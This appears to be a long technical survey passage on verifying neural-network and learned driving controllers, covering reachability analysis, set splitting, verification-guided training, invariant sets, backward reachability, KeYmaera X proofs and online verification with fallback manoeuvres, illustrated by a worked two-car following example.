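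Their theorem states that the method finds the smallest-volume polytope containing the reachable states, but they prove only that the polytope contains them. The relaxation in the semidefinite program generally leaves some slack, though this does not affect soundness.

The result covers half a second of driving in a single lane, or about 10 m at 20 m/s. The vehicle models are linear, and the starting speeds are within 0.1 m/s of each other. Every car in the platoon runs a known network, so there are no human drivers, and the reference speed is given. The result is good evidence that separate calculation saves time, but it provides little evidence about mixed traffic.

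### Lane changes and branching

Changing lanes is a discrete choice, and a car follows different equations while changing lanes than while keeping its lane. Engineers describe such a system with modes, such as "cruise" or "switch left", and conditions for moving between them.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users write these rules in Python. In its running example, a car starts moving to the left lane when another car is between 6 and 8 m ahead in its own lane. It returns to cruising once it has moved far enough sideways. The map determines which lane changes are possible, so a car can't switch to a lane that doesn't exist.

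Suppose the computed distance to the car ahead is between 7 and 9 m. Only some of these states trigger the lane change, so Verse has to branch, as a verifier does for a policy with discrete actions. This produces a tree in which each node holds a set of states and one mode for each car. If each of three cars might or might not change modes at ten successive steps, there could be 8¹⁰ branches, about a billion.

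Most combinations of modes never occur in practice, and Verse computes only those that the cars can reach. Seven cars with just three modes each have 2,187 combinations. In a test with seven cars on five parallel lanes, Verse explored 37 combinations and finished in 90 s on a laptop.

Loose sets increase the branching because they satisfy conditions that the real cars never meet. On a map with three cars, Verse explored 7 mode combinations in 41 s with one method for computing motion, and 49 in 2,003 s with another. Sensor noise has a similar effect. In a test on a curved road, Verse found a possible violation after four combinations with exact sensors, but found one in the first combination with a half-metre error in the perceived positions of other cars. A small number of combinations can therefore mean that the analysis stopped early because it found a possible violation.

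Verse encloses states in boxes and computes a new box at every mode change. On a gearbox benchmark with frequent changes, its final set was 1,915 times the size of the initial set, compared with 17.6 times for CORA and 2.2 times for JuliaReach, another reachability tool.

The car results don't test a learned controller, because the cars steer by a fixed formula and only the drones in the tests have neural networks. In most tests, Verse also relies on DryVR, a method that simulates sample runs and fits a bound on how far nearby runs can drift apart. A "safe" verdict is then a proof only if the bound holds for every run, including those not simulated.

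Verse lets only one car change mode at a time. If two could do so at the same moment, it tries both orders. Li, Braught and colleagues show that the order makes no difference if neither change affects what the other car observes. But suppose cars in the left and right lanes both see an empty middle lane, and each can see which lane the other has chosen. In either order, the second car sees the first one's choice and stays where it is. On a real road, both might move before either could react. An analyst can include that case by modelling a delay between seeing and acting.

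### A changing set of neighbours

Verse and the platoon study both start with a fixed list of cars. On a real road, cars enter and leave sensor range, and the car directly ahead can change. In the two-car example, if another vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead of the ego car at the same speed, the observed gap drops at once from 20 to 10 m, and the policy goes from no acceleration to full braking. The verifier should treat this as a change of mode, with one branch for each vehicle that could be directly ahead. A single box covering gaps from 10 to 20 m would be sound, but most of those gaps would not correspond to any real vehicle.

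The problem is older than learned controllers. *Distributed Autonomous Systems (Benchmark Proposal)* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) proposes twelve test problems in which two to ten robots drive in formation and the links between them can change over time. Although the robots use ordinary control formulas, the proposal includes a safety analysis only for the case with two robots.

Verification is harder still when several cars are trained together by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Marzari and colleagues list verifying such systems among the open problems of 2026. The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of cars, and the networks often need memory to coordinate. For cooperating agents, they propose checking each policy separately and reporting a violation if any of them can break the requirement. They leave open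 when such checks are enough to show that the whole group is safe.

Separate checks are enough for the queue of cars above because each car's proof includes an explicit assumption about the car ahead, and another proof confirms that assumption. Without such assumptions, separate checks would miss a crash between two cars that merge into the same space from opposite sides, since each car's decision may be acceptable if the other stays in its lane.

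## Resolving an unknown verdict

After an unknown verdict, the analyst should first look for a real violation, because a single unsafe run proves that the controller is unsafe. If none turns up, the analyst should find out which approximation error makes the reachable set too large, then reduce it by using a tighter method or splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. Changing the controller should be the last resort, because proofs about the old controller don't apply to a retrained one.

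### Searching for a violating run

In car-following, the search minimises the smallest gap between the cars during a run. It varies the starting state and the disturbances, simulates each choice and keeps the ones that bring the cars closest together.

Simulating from the corners of the initial set is a first try that takes little computation. In the two-car example, the gap after two steps depends on the starting gap, the starting relative speed and the lead vehicle's first acceleration, so trying both extremes of each takes eight runs. None of them violates the 17.8 m requirement. Over three steps, the worst corner violates it, as the earlier simulation showed, so an analyst checking three steps can stop searching.

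Starting from a corner of the initial set also exposed violations in the 2026 competition. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach started the model airplane with every uncertain variable at its highest value and found a violation within seven control periods. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models, both falsified a double-pendulum controller from the same kind of corner.

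A policy that bends sharply can have its worst case in the middle of the set, though, and random sampling easily misses rare violations. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) picked six controllers for CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They chose controllers that kept the pole up for nearly all of the 500 steps on average, but could not prove any of them safe for even 200 steps. For one of the six, only 12 of 100 million random starting states led to a violation within 200 steps. A test with 1,000 random runs would have had about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding one.

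After a failed proof, the analyst can narrow the search for a violation by splitting the initial set and verifying each piece separately. If most pieces pass, any violation must start in one of the remaining pieces.

### Finding the dominant error

If the search finds nothing, the analyst can change one part of the calculation at a time and see what happens to the overlap. The crudest interval method treats the action as independent of the state and draws a new box after every step. For the two-car example it gives:

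| Change to the calculation | Lowest computed gap after two steps (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.50 |
| The lead vehicle keeps its speed | 17.75 |
| The cars start at exactly g = 20, r = 0 | 19.75 |
| Policy substituted into the vehicle model | 17.90 |
| Policy substituted, no box between steps | 18.00 |

The bounds on the network are exact here, so they don't cause the unknown verdict. The computed gap is still below 17.8 m even if the lead driver never brakes, so the lead driver isn't the main cause either. Substituting the policy is enough to prove the requirement without changing the theorem. Fixing the lead vehicle's speed or the starting state is useful for diagnosis, but using it as a remedy would weaken the theorem.

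On a larger problem, simulated states help to tell the causes apart:

| Cause | How it shows | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Loose network bound | The computed range of actions is much wider than the actions the policy takes in states sampled from the set | Better slopes, or exact treatment of a few neurons |
| Lost dependency | The range of actions is about right, but the next set is much larger than the sampled next states require | Putting the network's linear bounds into the vehicle model |
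| Wrapping | Each single step is tight, but the sets keep growing while simulated runs converge | Zonotopes, Taylor models or better face directions |
| Wide initial set | Small pieces of the initial set pass on their own | Splitting |
| Other drivers | The set grows wide even from a single starting state | Narrower limits on W, if someone can justify them, or a more cautious controller |

A tiny error per step can still change the verdict. König and colleagues took 18,581 boxes from their CartPole calculations and compared each computed next box with the smallest box around the true next states. The median excess was at most 0.02 per cent of the width in every dimension. But the controllers they verify are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one state variable at a time with a threshold. If a box extends slightly past a threshold, it includes a second action that no real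 run takes there, and the calculation then carries an extra branch.

To test how much the over-approximation contributed, the part of the initial set that led to the first violation was split into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed the step at which the unsplit calculation had failed, so the over-approximation had caused most of those first violations.

### Splitting and branch and bound

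Splitting the initial set is sound because the pieces together cover it, so if no run from any piece reaches the unsafe set, no run from the whole set does. Splitting helps because, on smaller pieces, fewer neurons are undecided, the linear bounds are tighter, and the analysis loses less information about how variables depend on each other.

In the two-car example, the crudest interval method proves the requirement once the pieces are small enough. Suppose that the analyst halves the range of r. The worst piece has r in [−1, 0], where the ego vehicle accelerates at no more than 0.2 m/s², compared with 1 m/s² on the whole set. The relative speed after one step then can't fall below −1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −1.6 m/s, so the gap after two steps is at least 18.5 − 0.8 = 17.7 m. Other splits give:

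| Parts of g | Parts of r | Pieces | Lowest computed gap after two steps (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 17.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 17.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 17.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 17.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 17.85 |

The exact value is 18.0 m. Four pieces reach the threshold with nothing to spare, so a tool that rounds its bounds outwards to cover floating-point errors would still report an overlap. Eight pieces prove the requirement. All the entries follow one formula, in which Δg and Δr are the widths of a piece:

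lowest computed gap = 18.0 − 0.05Δg − 0.2Δr

Narrowing r is four times as effective as narrowing g by the same amount. Splitting g alone into eight pieces would give only 17.59 m. Splitting the lead driver's range of accelerations does not help, because the piece that contains full braking gives the same bound as before.

Most of the eight pieces were not close to failing. Branch and bound saves work by splitting only the pieces that fail. Here the whole set fails, so the method halves it in r. The half with r in [0, 1] passes with 18.5 m, and the half with r in [−1, 0] fails. Halving the failed piece again gives 18.2 m for r in [−0.5, 0], which passes, and 17.8 m for r in [−1, −0.5], which fails. Splitting that last piece in g gives two pieces that pass, with 17.85 and 18.8 m. The proof ends with four pieces after seven calculations.

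A verifier can also branch on whether a neuron is on or off, as exact star-set analysis does. This suits networks with many inputs, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

The closer the system comes to a violation, the more pieces the proof needs. If the required gap were 17.99 m instead of 17.8 m, the proof would need 1,600 equal pieces. If the system violates the requirement, branch and bound keeps splitting around the bad starting states and never finishes. This is another reason to search for violations first.

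The number of state variables matters even more. In this example, cutting the error to a tenth means dividing each width by ten. That takes 100 pieces for two variables, but 100 million for the eight variables of two cars that steer. At a tenth of a second per piece, one processor would need almost four months. The pieces are independent, so many processors can share the work, but adding a few more variables cancels the speedup.

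The quadrotor benchmark in the competition has six uncertain starting values, each between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for values between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full initial set would take 10¹² pieces of that size. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and just under an hour, while CORA finished in 33 s. It is usually better to tighten the method's over-approximation before splitting the initial set.

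The timing of a split also matters, because splitting can prevent an error but can't remove impossible states that are already in the set. After one step, the crudest method's box contains the state g = 18.5, r = −2, which no run reaches. If the analyst splits this box, one of the pieces still contains that state, and the gap after the next step again comes out as 17.5 m.

Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) describe a similar limit for backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead to it, in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*. Splitting the set at the current step tightens the network's bounds at that step. But the calculation still uses looser bounds that hold over whole sets for the steps already covered, so beyond a certain point more splitting doesn't reduce the error. By also splitting the unsafe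 set at the start, they reduced the error by a factor of almost ten in the same computing time.

### Set-based training and the navigation benchmark

If the sets stay too large, or the search finds a real violation, the analyst can change the controller. Set-based training replaces each individual state used in ordinary training with a small set around it, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and uses those bounds to update the network's weights. For example, it can add a penalty for the width of the output set to the usual measure of performance. The trained network then gives similar actions in similar states, which slows the growth of the reachable sets.

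The competition's navigation benchmark measures how much this helps a verifier. A robot must go around a square obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds, during which its controller makes 30 decisions. Its starting position is uncertain, while its heading and speed start at zero. The benchmark has two controllers, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by set-based training. They have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons.

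| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 pieces | 22.5 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous control) | No result | 32.6 s, 225 pieces |

CORA had to split the initial set recursively to verify the ordinary controller. It verified the controller produced by set-based training about 180 times faster, but CROWN-Reach verified that controller only six times faster than the ordinary one, so the speedup depends heavily on the tool. The benchmark also has just one controller of each kind, and another training run might give a different ratio.

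CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both controllers for the same starting positions, obstacle and goal. By the benchmark's standard, the controllers are therefore equally safe, and set-based training only made the proof easier to compute. Sasaki and colleagues give no figures on how directly or smoothly the two robots drive, so the benchmark can't show whether set-based training made the driving worse.

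A controller's label is a poor guide to whether it will be verified. The double-pendulum benchmark also has a "more robust" and a "less robust" controller, but the comparison is unfair because the more robust one has to keep the pendulum within narrower limits. Three tools falsified the more robust controller, and two of those three verified the less robust one.

### Using the verifier's result as a training signal

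Set-based training analyzes only the network. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) run a closed-loop verifier during training and compute two numbers from each reachable set, one for safety and one for reaching the goal. If the reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, the safety number is minus the size of the overlap. Otherwise, it is the square of the shortest distance between the two sets. The goal number is computed the same way from the goal set but with the signs reversed, so it is positive when the reachable set overlaps the goal. Training adjusts the controller until both numbers are positive.

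They also tried the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a mass spread evenly over one set would have to move to be spread evenly over the other. Unlike the shortest distance, it takes the whole set into account.

The verifier is a complicated program with no formula for its derivative. Wang and colleagues therefore change the controller's parameters θ by a small amount p in both directions, run the verifier on each version and estimate the slope of the safety or goal number d:

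slope ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

This works with any verifier but can take a lot of computation. A network with two inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output has 81 parameters, so changing each one separately would take 162 verifier runs, two per parameter, for a single update.

An overlap between the over-approximated reachable set and the goal doesn't prove that even one run reaches the goal, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states. After training, Wang and colleagues therefore search for a part of the initial set from which they can prove that every run reaches the goal. They tested the method on a linear cruise-control system and on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system. On both, they report faster convergence than the baseline methods and higher rates of safe and goal-reaching runs.

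The hybrid-zonotope method of Chung and Kousik computes its gradient directly. It trains the network to increase the scaling factor described earlier, at which the output set just touches the unsafe region. A mixed-integer program computes this factor, and its solution often stays the same after a small change in the weights, so the derivative can be zero or fail to exist. Chung and Kousik therefore let the on/off factors take intermediate values when computing the gradient, and run an exact check after every five updates.

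They use whole sets because repairing one bad point at a time can break other points. In their tests, a network with 20 neurons took 0.11 s to repair, compared with 1,598 s for an earlier method of theirs. A network with 240 neurons took 48 s. Almost all of that time was spent on the gradient, and the exact check took a third of a second.

Chung and Kousik also trained a controller for a car that drifts into a parking space. Given the starting position, the controller chooses two parameters of the manoeuvre, and a second network predicts the car's path. At first the predicted paths hit the obstacles. After 80 updates, which took 14 s, the exact check showed that none did, even with a margin for the second network's errors. But this margin came from sampled manoeuvres, so the guarantee fails if the prediction is further off for a manoeuvre outside the sample.

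The training can also fail, depending on the optimizer and learning rate. In a simpler test, with a controller of only three neurons, it took 625 updates to find a safe controller, but it found none when Chung and Kousik used plain gradient descent or too high a learning rate.

Reachable sets can guide training even when no safety proof follows. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) plan a path past obstacles for a simple car model. For each step, they compute a zonotope of states from which suitable commands can still bring the car safely to its target. They train a network to steer from each zonotope towards the centre of the next. The loss grows with distance from that centre, with an extra exponential penalty for states outside the zonotope.

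On each of three paths, all 1,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target, although the disturbances were three times as large as the stated limits. Xu and colleagues conclude that a future run will succeed with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. This statistical guarantee depends on future starts and disturbances coming from the same random distribution as the tests, and it would still allow one failure per thousand manoeuvres. They acknowledge that the controller has no formal safety guarantee, and consider reachability tools impractical for so many time steps.

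### VESPA: repairing a policy from counterexamples

VESPA, a method by König and colleagues, uses a failed proof to choose where further training should start. It works on decision trees because each leaf covers a box of states, which lets a box-based verifier split the reachable set exactly by action. The verifier also discards any piece that lies inside another with the same action.

If a piece leaves the safe region, VESPA reverses the recorded actions, by ten steps for CartPole, to find the earlier states that led to it. Training from the piece itself would be useless, because the failure has already happened. Half of the new training runs start in those earlier states and half in the usual ones, so that the policy still handles ordinary situations. The verifier then checks the new tree. On CartPole, VESPA keeps the tree only if the proof extends at least as far as before.

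The CartPole tests covered 48 runs. The verifier proved the trees safe for 63.8 steps on average at the start and for at least 92.7 steps at the end. At CartPole's usual time step of 0.02 s, that is an increase from about 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. No tree reached the target of 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs.

The second test was the mountain car described earlier, which had to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. Initially, VESPA could prove this for 56 per cent of the starting positions on average. In 53 of 60 runs, it could prove it for every starting position after at most five rounds of training.

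König and colleagues also ran the same loop without counterexamples, starting all training runs in the usual states. That version reached 85.2 proven steps on CartPole and produced 46 fully proven mountain-car policies, so most of the improvement came from training further and using the verifier to select which trees to keep. The counterexamples mainly sped up the improvement. On CartPole, two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. Their full effect may be larger, because the memory limit stopped more of the runs that used them.

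Neither problem involves traffic, and a neural driving policy would first have to be converted into a decision tree. A tree can be extracted from a network, but the proof then covers only the tree, so the car has to use the tree as its controller.

### Is a verifiable policy safer?

VESPA's CartPole policies kept the pole up for 423 steps on average, down from 496. König and colleagues suggest that this is because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts up to 500. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version without counterexamples stopped at the same point and still scored 477. The median for VESPA was 492, which means that a minority of policies that got much worse caused most of the loss. On the mountain car, the score rose from 84 to 92 with or without counterexamples. Safety in that task meant reaching the goal, so the proof and the task required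 the same behavior.

In driving they can pull apart. Chung and Kousik point out that a network can avoid an unsafe region trivially by giving the same harmless output for every input. The two-car example shows how training for an easier proof can lead there. Suppose that training multiplies the policy's response by a factor c, so that a = c(0.2(g − 20) + 0.8r):

| c | Lowest gap by the crudest interval method (m) | True lowest gap (m) |
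|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.50 | 18.00 |
| 0.5 | 17.625 | 17.875 |
| 0 | 17.75 | 17.75 |

With the crudest method, the computed gap grows as the response gets weaker, while the true gap shrinks. At c = 0 the calculation is exact, but the car no longer reacts to anything and violates the requirement. The method doesn't account for the policy's braking when the gap is closing, only for the wider range of actions that a stronger response produces. If the policy is instead substituted into the vehicle model and the reachable states are enclosed in a box after each step, the computed gap is 17.75 + 0.15c, so training would strengthen the response. The verifier used in training should therefore be tight enough to capture what makes the controller safe.

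If training can also add a constant to the action, even the crudest method produces a proof. For the policy that brakes at 2 m/s² in every state, the computed and true lowest gaps are both 18.25 m. This policy meets the requirement but is useless for driving, which is why Wang and colleagues include a goal in their training signal and why a driving requirement should include some measure of progress.

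A "verified" verdict from a sound verifier holds however the policy was produced. But it doesn't mean the policy is safer than the one it replaced, which may also have been safe, perhaps by a wider margin. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes might also cope better with disturbances outside W, but the navigation benchmark doesn't test this. To find out, the analyst would have to run both policies under the same disturbances, including some beyond the proven limits, and compare their smallest gaps, travel times and hard braking.

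## Extending the proof beyond the horizon

The proof for the two-car example covers one second. In the run simulated earlier, which starts with a gap of 19 m closing at 1 m/s behind a lead driver who keeps braking at 1 m/s², the gap falls to 17.525 m at the third step and breaks the requirement of 17.8 m. If the braking continues, the gap in the model tends to 15 m, where the ego vehicle brakes exactly as hard as the lead vehicle. (Real cars would stop at some point, which the model ignores.)

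A proof for N steps therefore doesn't cover step N + 1. Computing more steps extends the horizon, but the proof still ends at a finite step. The 17.8 m requirement can't be proved beyond two steps, because it is false for every longer horizon. But an analyst may still be able to prove that the gap never falls below some smaller value, or that the car always has a safe maneuver available.

### Invariant sets

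A set S is invariant if every allowed step from a state in S ends in S. If S also contains the initial set and shares no state with the unsafe set, the system is safe at every future step. The proof is by induction and only requires computing one step from S.

No box is invariant in the two-car example. The lead driver can brake, so the box must include some states in which the gap is closing. It then also pairs the smallest gap with a closing speed, and the next gap falls outside the box. Other coordinates work better. Take the gap g and the quantity z = 0.2(g − 20) + 0.8r, which equals the ego vehicle's acceleration as long as it lies between −2 and 2. In that range the updates are

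g' − 20 = 0.875(g − 20) + 0.625z

z' = −0.025(g − 20) + 0.725z + 0.4a_lead

Let S contain all states with g in [10, 25] and z in [−2, 1]. After one step from S, with a_lead in [−1, 0], the extremes are:

- lowest gap: 20 − 8.75 − 1.25 = 10 m
- highest gap: 20 + 4.375 + 0.625 = 25 m
- lowest z: −0.125 − 1.45 − 0.4 = −1.975
- highest z: 0.25 + 0.725 = 0.975

All four lie within the limits of S, so S is invariant. The initial set lies inside S, since its gaps run from 19 to 21 m and its values of z from −1 to 1. The gap therefore never falls below 10 m, however long the cars drive. This bound is loose, because the smallest gap the model can produce is just under 15 m. A shape with more faces would give a bound closer to that.

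The guarantee requires the limit on the lead driver's braking. If the lead vehicle could brake at 3 m/s² indefinitely, no safe invariant set would exist in this model, because the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 2 m/s² and the gap would shrink without limit.

Reachability software can also find an invariant set automatically. If a computed set E(j) lies inside an earlier one, E(i), then every state reachable after step j is already contained in the sets from E(i) to E(j−1). The system is therefore safe for all time if none of the sets up to step j touches the unsafe set. This argument also requires the policy, the vehicle model and the disturbance limits to stay the same over time.

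E(k+1) must also contain the successors of every state in E(k), including states that no real run reaches. Methods that trace everything back to the starting values can break this condition, because their intervals for step k may include unreachable states whose successors fall outside the intervals for step k+1. The analyst then has to restart the calculation from E(i) before relying on the containment.

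In the two-car example, the search fails if it starts from the initial set, because the exact reachable sets spread towards a gap of about 15 m and none fits inside an earlier one. The usual remedy is to start from a larger set, and the search succeeds after one step when it starts from S. Designers can also build the set together with the controller. Xu and colleagues cite a method that trains a network along with a polytope, inside which the network can keep the system despite disturbances.

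### Working backwards from the collision

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states from which the policy leads into it. The states one step before the unsafe set form its backprojection, and repeating the calculation gives the states two steps before, then three, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the initial set, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

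The two-car example shows what this adds to a forward calculation. As long as the policy is in its linear range, some allowed behaviour of the lead driver takes the gap below 17.8 m in exactly two steps if

0.95(g − 20) + 0.8r < −1.95

and in exactly three steps if

0.87(g − 20) + 0.955r < −1.55

No state in the initial set satisfies the two-step condition. The three-step condition holds in a triangle at one corner, covering about 1 per cent of the set, where the gap is below 19.32 m and the closing speed is above 0.71 m/s. The backward calculation identifies which initial states lead to failure at the third step, whereas a forward calculation would show only that some run fails at that step.

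Switching from forward to backward analysis takes little more than a change of variables when the system has no network. With a network, one would have to find all inputs that produce a given output, and this set can be unbounded, because a ReLU returns zero for every negative input and many weight matrices have no inverse. In the two-car policy, for example, the action −2 could come from any state with z at or below −2.

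Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid inverting the network. For a linear vehicle model, each step back takes three calculations:

1. Ignore the network and find a box of all states from which any action within the control limits could lead to the target set.
2. Run CROWN forwards over this box to get linear bounds on the network's action.
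3. For each state variable, solve two linear programs for its smallest and largest value among the states from which an action within those bounds leads to the target.

The result is a smaller box that contains every state from which the policy reaches the target. This box becomes the target for the next step back. Their model has no disturbance, but the linear programs could include a lead driver's acceleration as one more unknown.

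The wrapping effect occurs here too, because the method draws a new box at each step. Rober and colleagues reduce it by requiring the states to pass through all the later boxes on the way to the original target. On a double integrator, this cut the error of the last set from about 22 times the area of the smallest box around the true set to 2.7 times, and raised the computing time from 1.3 to 3.4 s.

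Their main test used a robot that drives towards a square obstacle. The network steers it above or below the obstacle, depending on where it starts, and the initial set covers both cases. Reach-LP, the forward method described earlier, encloses all possible positions in one convex set, which has to stretch across the obstacle once the two groups of runs separate. The computed set therefore overlapped the obstacle, although no simulated run hit it. The backward sets over the same nine steps stayed close to the obstacle and never reached the initial set, which proved the robot safe. The forward calculation took 0.5 s and the backward one 2.35 s.

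Splitting the initial set wouldn't easily fix the forward method, because some piece would still straddle the dividing line unless the cut followed that line exactly. Under the formula that the network was trained to imitate, a robot that starts exactly on the dividing line slows down and stops in front of the obstacle, so it stays safe but never gets past.

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) extended the method to nonlinear vehicle models and found a fault in a controller they had just proved safe. In this version, the network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, where both 0 and 2π mean "drive right". The correct heading is near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it must output π, which means "drive left", somewhere between those positions. To the right of the obstacle,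 this output sends the robot back into it.

The proof holds because the robot starts on the left. But the backward sets stretched far to the right, which led Rober and colleagues to the fault. With headings from −π to π, the fault would have appeared on the left, where the robot starts, and the system would have been unsafe. A forward calculation from the same initial set would have revealed no sign of the fault.

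Backward analysis can also remove the time limit. If the backprojection of the unsafe set lies inside the unsafe set, no state outside the set can ever enter it, and the calculation can stop. Rober and colleagues used this on a drone model with six state variables, where one step back was enough. However, the unsafe set in that test includes only speeds of up to 1 along each axis, so a drone that hit the obstacle at a higher speed would not count as having collided, and the result does not rule out such a crash.

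Without limits on the state, backward sets can also become needlessly large, because a vehicle with an unrealistically high speed could reach the obstacle from almost anywhere. The analyst has to supply a range of realistic states, and the proof assumes that the vehicle never leaves that range.

### Theorem proving for a highway agent

A proof that allows hard braking has to include both cars' speeds, which the two-car model leaves out. The formula for stopping distance squares these speeds, so the safe sets are curved. Theorem provers can handle such formulas symbolically.

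In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car avoids collisions for an unlimited time. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The model has the ego car and one other car, ahead or behind, in a single straight lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within physical limits. The ego car decides at least once every T seconds, and its brakes may be weaker than the other car's.

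Consider the case with the other car ahead. Let d be the distance between the two cars' reference points, L the length of a car, v_e and v_o the speeds of the ego and the other car, b the braking that the ego car can always achieve, and B the hardest braking of the other car. The invariant requires d to be at least L now and

d + v_o²/(2B) > v_e²/(2b) + L

The second condition means that if both cars braked to a stop, they would still be at least a car length apart by this measure, so their bumpers would not touch. Before the ego car chooses an acceleration a for the next T seconds, it must have some distance to spare. If it won't stop within that time, the extra distance is

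(1 + a/b)(v_e T + aT²/2)

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and can both brake at 5 m/s², with T = 1 s and L = 5 m. The ego car may keep its speed only if d is more than 25 m, and may accelerate at 5 m/s² only if d is more than 50 m. If d is 25 m or less, it must brake.

The proof covers every controller that follows these rules, for any values of the constants. It also covers the motion between decisions, so it needs no separate margin for the length of a time step. To apply it to a network, a verifier checks that the network chooses an action the rules allow in every state satisfying the invariant. Checking single decisions is enough because the proof guarantees that an allowed action leads back to a state satisfying the invariant.

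Prebet and colleagues applied this check to reinforcement-learning agents trained in highway-env, a traffic simulator. They could not use the agents supplied with the case study, because those agents' "brake" action only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. So they trained a new network that chooses directly between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating.

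The verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which this network breaks the rules. Breaking the rules doesn't always lead to a crash, since they are designed for the worst that the car ahead could do. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from sample states in these regions. They found 538 crashes with the simulator's usual model of the car ahead and 3,593 when that car made an emergency stop. The ego car could have avoided all 538 by braking.

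They trace the failure mainly to the training. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the agent had little chance to learn how to respond. They trained a second, smaller network with more emergency stops and more varied starting states. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but the verifier still found thousands of faults:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
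| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Regions that break the rules | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, usual car ahead | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, braking car ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Verification time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |

The columns don't show which network is safer, because the scenarios differ and the crash counts come from states chosen for being dangerous. But the second column gives a strong reason not to rely on tests, since 1,000 clean runs had revealed none of these faults.

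A few of the crashes were errors caused by the simulator computing motion in steps that were too coarse. In 181 runs with the usual car ahead and 40 with the braking one, the ego car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, but the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all of these cases.

The theorem about the rules holds, but neither network follows those rules. The result also doesn't cover lane changes, and the check with up to five cars assumes that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it.

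### Repeating the proof while driving

A car can also avoid a long-horizon proof by repeatedly verifying its next few seconds of driving. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, verified an automated car's manoeuvres while it was driving and tested the method on a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The verifier needs to consider only the traffic around the car at that moment. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue for verifying each plan on the road because there are too many situations to verify in advance.

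A short proof repeated many times could still lead the car into a dead end. Each plan might be safe for three seconds, yet the car could arrive at a point from which every continuation ends in a crash. The solution is to attach a verified fallback manoeuvre to every plan, as *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes:

1. The car starts with a fallback manoeuvre that the verifier has already proved safe.
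2. The planner proposes what to do until the next planning step, together with a new fallback manoeuvre from there.
3. If the verifier proves both parts safe, the car carries out the first part and keeps the new fallback ready.
4. If not, the planner tries other plans. If none passes in time, the car carries out the old fallback.

By induction, the car always has a verified manoeuvre available, so the guarantee has no time limit. This requires each fallback to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system where a large language model makes the driving decisions, calls this an invariably safe state. On a motorway, the fallback could end by handing over to a cruise controller that has its own proof of correctness. The method therefore still needs an invariant set, but only for the end of the fallback.

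Suppose an ego car follows another car at 20 m/s with a gap of 12 m between bumpers, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The planner proposes to keep this speed for half a second, and the fallback is to brake fully after that. If the lead car brakes fully at once, it stops after 25 m and the ego car stops after 35 m. This leaves 2 m between them, so the plan passes.

Suppose the lead car does brake. Half a second later, it is travelling at 16 m/s and the gap is 11 m. The ego car would need a gap of more than 19 m to keep its speed for another half second, so the new plan fails and the ego car brakes. It stops 2 m behind the lead car, as the verifier had calculated. If the lead car had kept its speed, the gap would still be 12 m and the new plan would have passed.

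The choice of fallback determines how far ahead the verifier has to predict traffic. From 20 m/s, a car stops in 2.5 s at 8 m/s², in 5 s at 4 m/s² and in 10 s at 2 m/s². If the only limit on another vehicle is an acceleration of 8 m/s², the circle that contains its possible positions has a radius of 25, 100 or 400 m by the time the car stops. Traffic rules shrink these areas, but the verifier still rejects more plans when the fallback brakes gently. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

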